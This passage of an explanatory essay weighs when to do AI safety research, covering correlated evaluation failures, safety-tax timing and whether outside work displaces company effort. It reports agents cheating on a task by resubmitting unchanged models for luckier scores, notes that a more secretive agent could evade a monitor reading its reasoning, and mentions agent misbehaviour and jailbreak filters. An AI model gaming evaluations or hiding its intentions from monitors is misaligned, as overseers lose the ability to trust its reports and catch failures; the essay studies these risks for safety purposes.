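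Combining the evidence is also difficult, because AI agents that learned from the same data can make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of passing any one of them. If the studies were independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss the danger, it would pass all ten about 10% of the time.

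If AI builds the checks later, people will need to know whether they can trust them, and a hidden flaw in a widely used test would mislead everyone who relied on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several projects that people can start now. Researchers could ask agents to continue completed projects whose results the agents can't have seen, or hide errors in a collection of papers and measure which methods of review find them. They could also give non-experts a task that experts know how to mark, then see which kinds of AI help lead them to the right answer.

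Their paper makes an argument about future systems and doesn't measure how often automated research misleads people today. But there is already some evidence of the risk. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor in that study could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions openly, and a more secretive agent might be much harder to catch.

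### How the need for safety work changes

Whether people can wait also depends on when they will need the most safety work. People in the field call the extra burden of making AI safe a safety tax or alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, a short reference entry, describes Paul Christiano's distinction between getting developers to take on this burden and finding ways to reduce it.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) suggests treating the safety tax as a function of a technology's capability. If somebody can solve the problem permanently, the tax rises to a peak and then falls to almost nothing. If every new system brings new problems, the tax persists. The two patterns can also combine, with a high peak followed by a lower permanent tax. In software, replacing C with a memory-safe language is close to a one-time effort, while developers have to keep patching indefinitely.

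The timing of research matters most if the peak is high and arrives suddenly. Suppose safety normally requires 5% of a company's effort but requires 50% while its models pass through a particular range of capability. If that takes five years, the company has time to hire people and learn, but if it takes three months, the company has to rely mostly on existing methods and tests, plus whatever automated research it can check in time. There is less reason to hurry if the tax is permanent, because today's solution will need replacing anyway. Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow, so Cotton-Barratt's account helps explain the disagreement more than it helps settle it.

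### Whether safety work makes other people do less

Early safety work could also achieve less than it seems to, because preventing a visible incident may remove a reason for others to act. One argument from 2026 compares the process to a thermostat. On this account, alarming incidents make companies and governments put more effort into safety. That effort prevents some incidents, so people worry less and the effort falls again.

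Free outside research may similarly lead AI companies to spend less on safety. A company will pay for some safety work anyway, because it wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. If outsiders do that work for free, the company can spend the money on making its models more capable. If 100 hours of outside work lead companies to cut 60 hours of their own, the net gain is only 40 hours. In the strongest form of the argument, companies cut almost as many hours as outsiders add, so the net gain is close to zero.

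On this view, funders should prefer work that companies wouldn't do and that doesn't prevent early warnings, such as finding ways to verify compliance with an international treaty on AI. Companies might even hold back some methods for controlling AI agents until the agents could take over if those methods weren't used. Smaller incidents could then alert people while the damage was still limited.

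Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and scientists lost interest in antibiotic resistance in the 1950s while companies kept finding new drugs. But OpenAI did very little after the agents misbehaved earlier, in May and June 2026. The argument depends on how much safety effort companies cut when outsiders do more, which nobody has measured.

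Research can also lead companies to adopt safeguards they had refused to pay for, by making those safeguards cheaper. Anthropic's newer filters, for example, need far less extra computing power than its first ones, which makes similar filters much easier for other companies to justify.

Some safety work, such as better monitoring, reveals incidents that people would otherwise miss, so by the logic of the thermostat it should lead to more effort. Deliberately leaving out safeguards would expose people to harm in the hope that others drew the right lesson. Companies also need time to install and test control methods, so those that waited for the right moment could easily miss it. The argument does give good reason to ask what companies would have done anyway, but it only weakly supports letting preventable incidents happen.

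### Research that is still useful if the prediction is wrong

A researcher choosing a project can allow for a wrong prediction by multiplying the time the project would save by the chance that it will be useful. Suppose one project would save 300 days against a particular threat, but that threat has only a 10% chance of being the one that appears. The expected saving is 30 days. A second project would save only 60 days but would work against 80% of the likely threats, so its expected saving is 48 days. If AI later makes research on a specific threat ten times faster, the first project's expected saving falls to 3 days. The second project keeps its value if it shortens a stage that AI can't speed up, such as a human trial.

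Some measures, such as air filters and memory-safe languages, work even when no one knows what the threat is. Research on such measures is therefore unlikely to be wasted if people predict the wrong threat. Such research includes the studies of far-UVC lamps in ordinary buildings that have yet to be done.

Research on families of threats depends more on the prediction, but not completely. Scientists using the prototype-pathogen approach only have to choose a relative of the virus that eventually appears. Graham and McLellan succeeded with an even looser connection, since they began with RSV, which isn't a coronavirus.

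For AI models, one of the most useful tools would be a system, proposed by Chen and colleagues, that builds a realistic evaluation from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. The evaluation would be hard for the model to recognise as a test. Automated researchers could then start work soon after an incident, even one that nobody had predicted. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems to forecast those of the next generation. That seems less dependable, because the forecasts would probably be worst for failures unlike any in the past.

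Some specific work can wait if the general method is ready. A developer using the method that Peng and colleagues tested gains little by trying to guess next year's jailbreaks and train filters against them now. But before those jailbreaks appear, the developer does need a working version of the method, a set of harmless requests for checking the filters, and staff who have practised using both.
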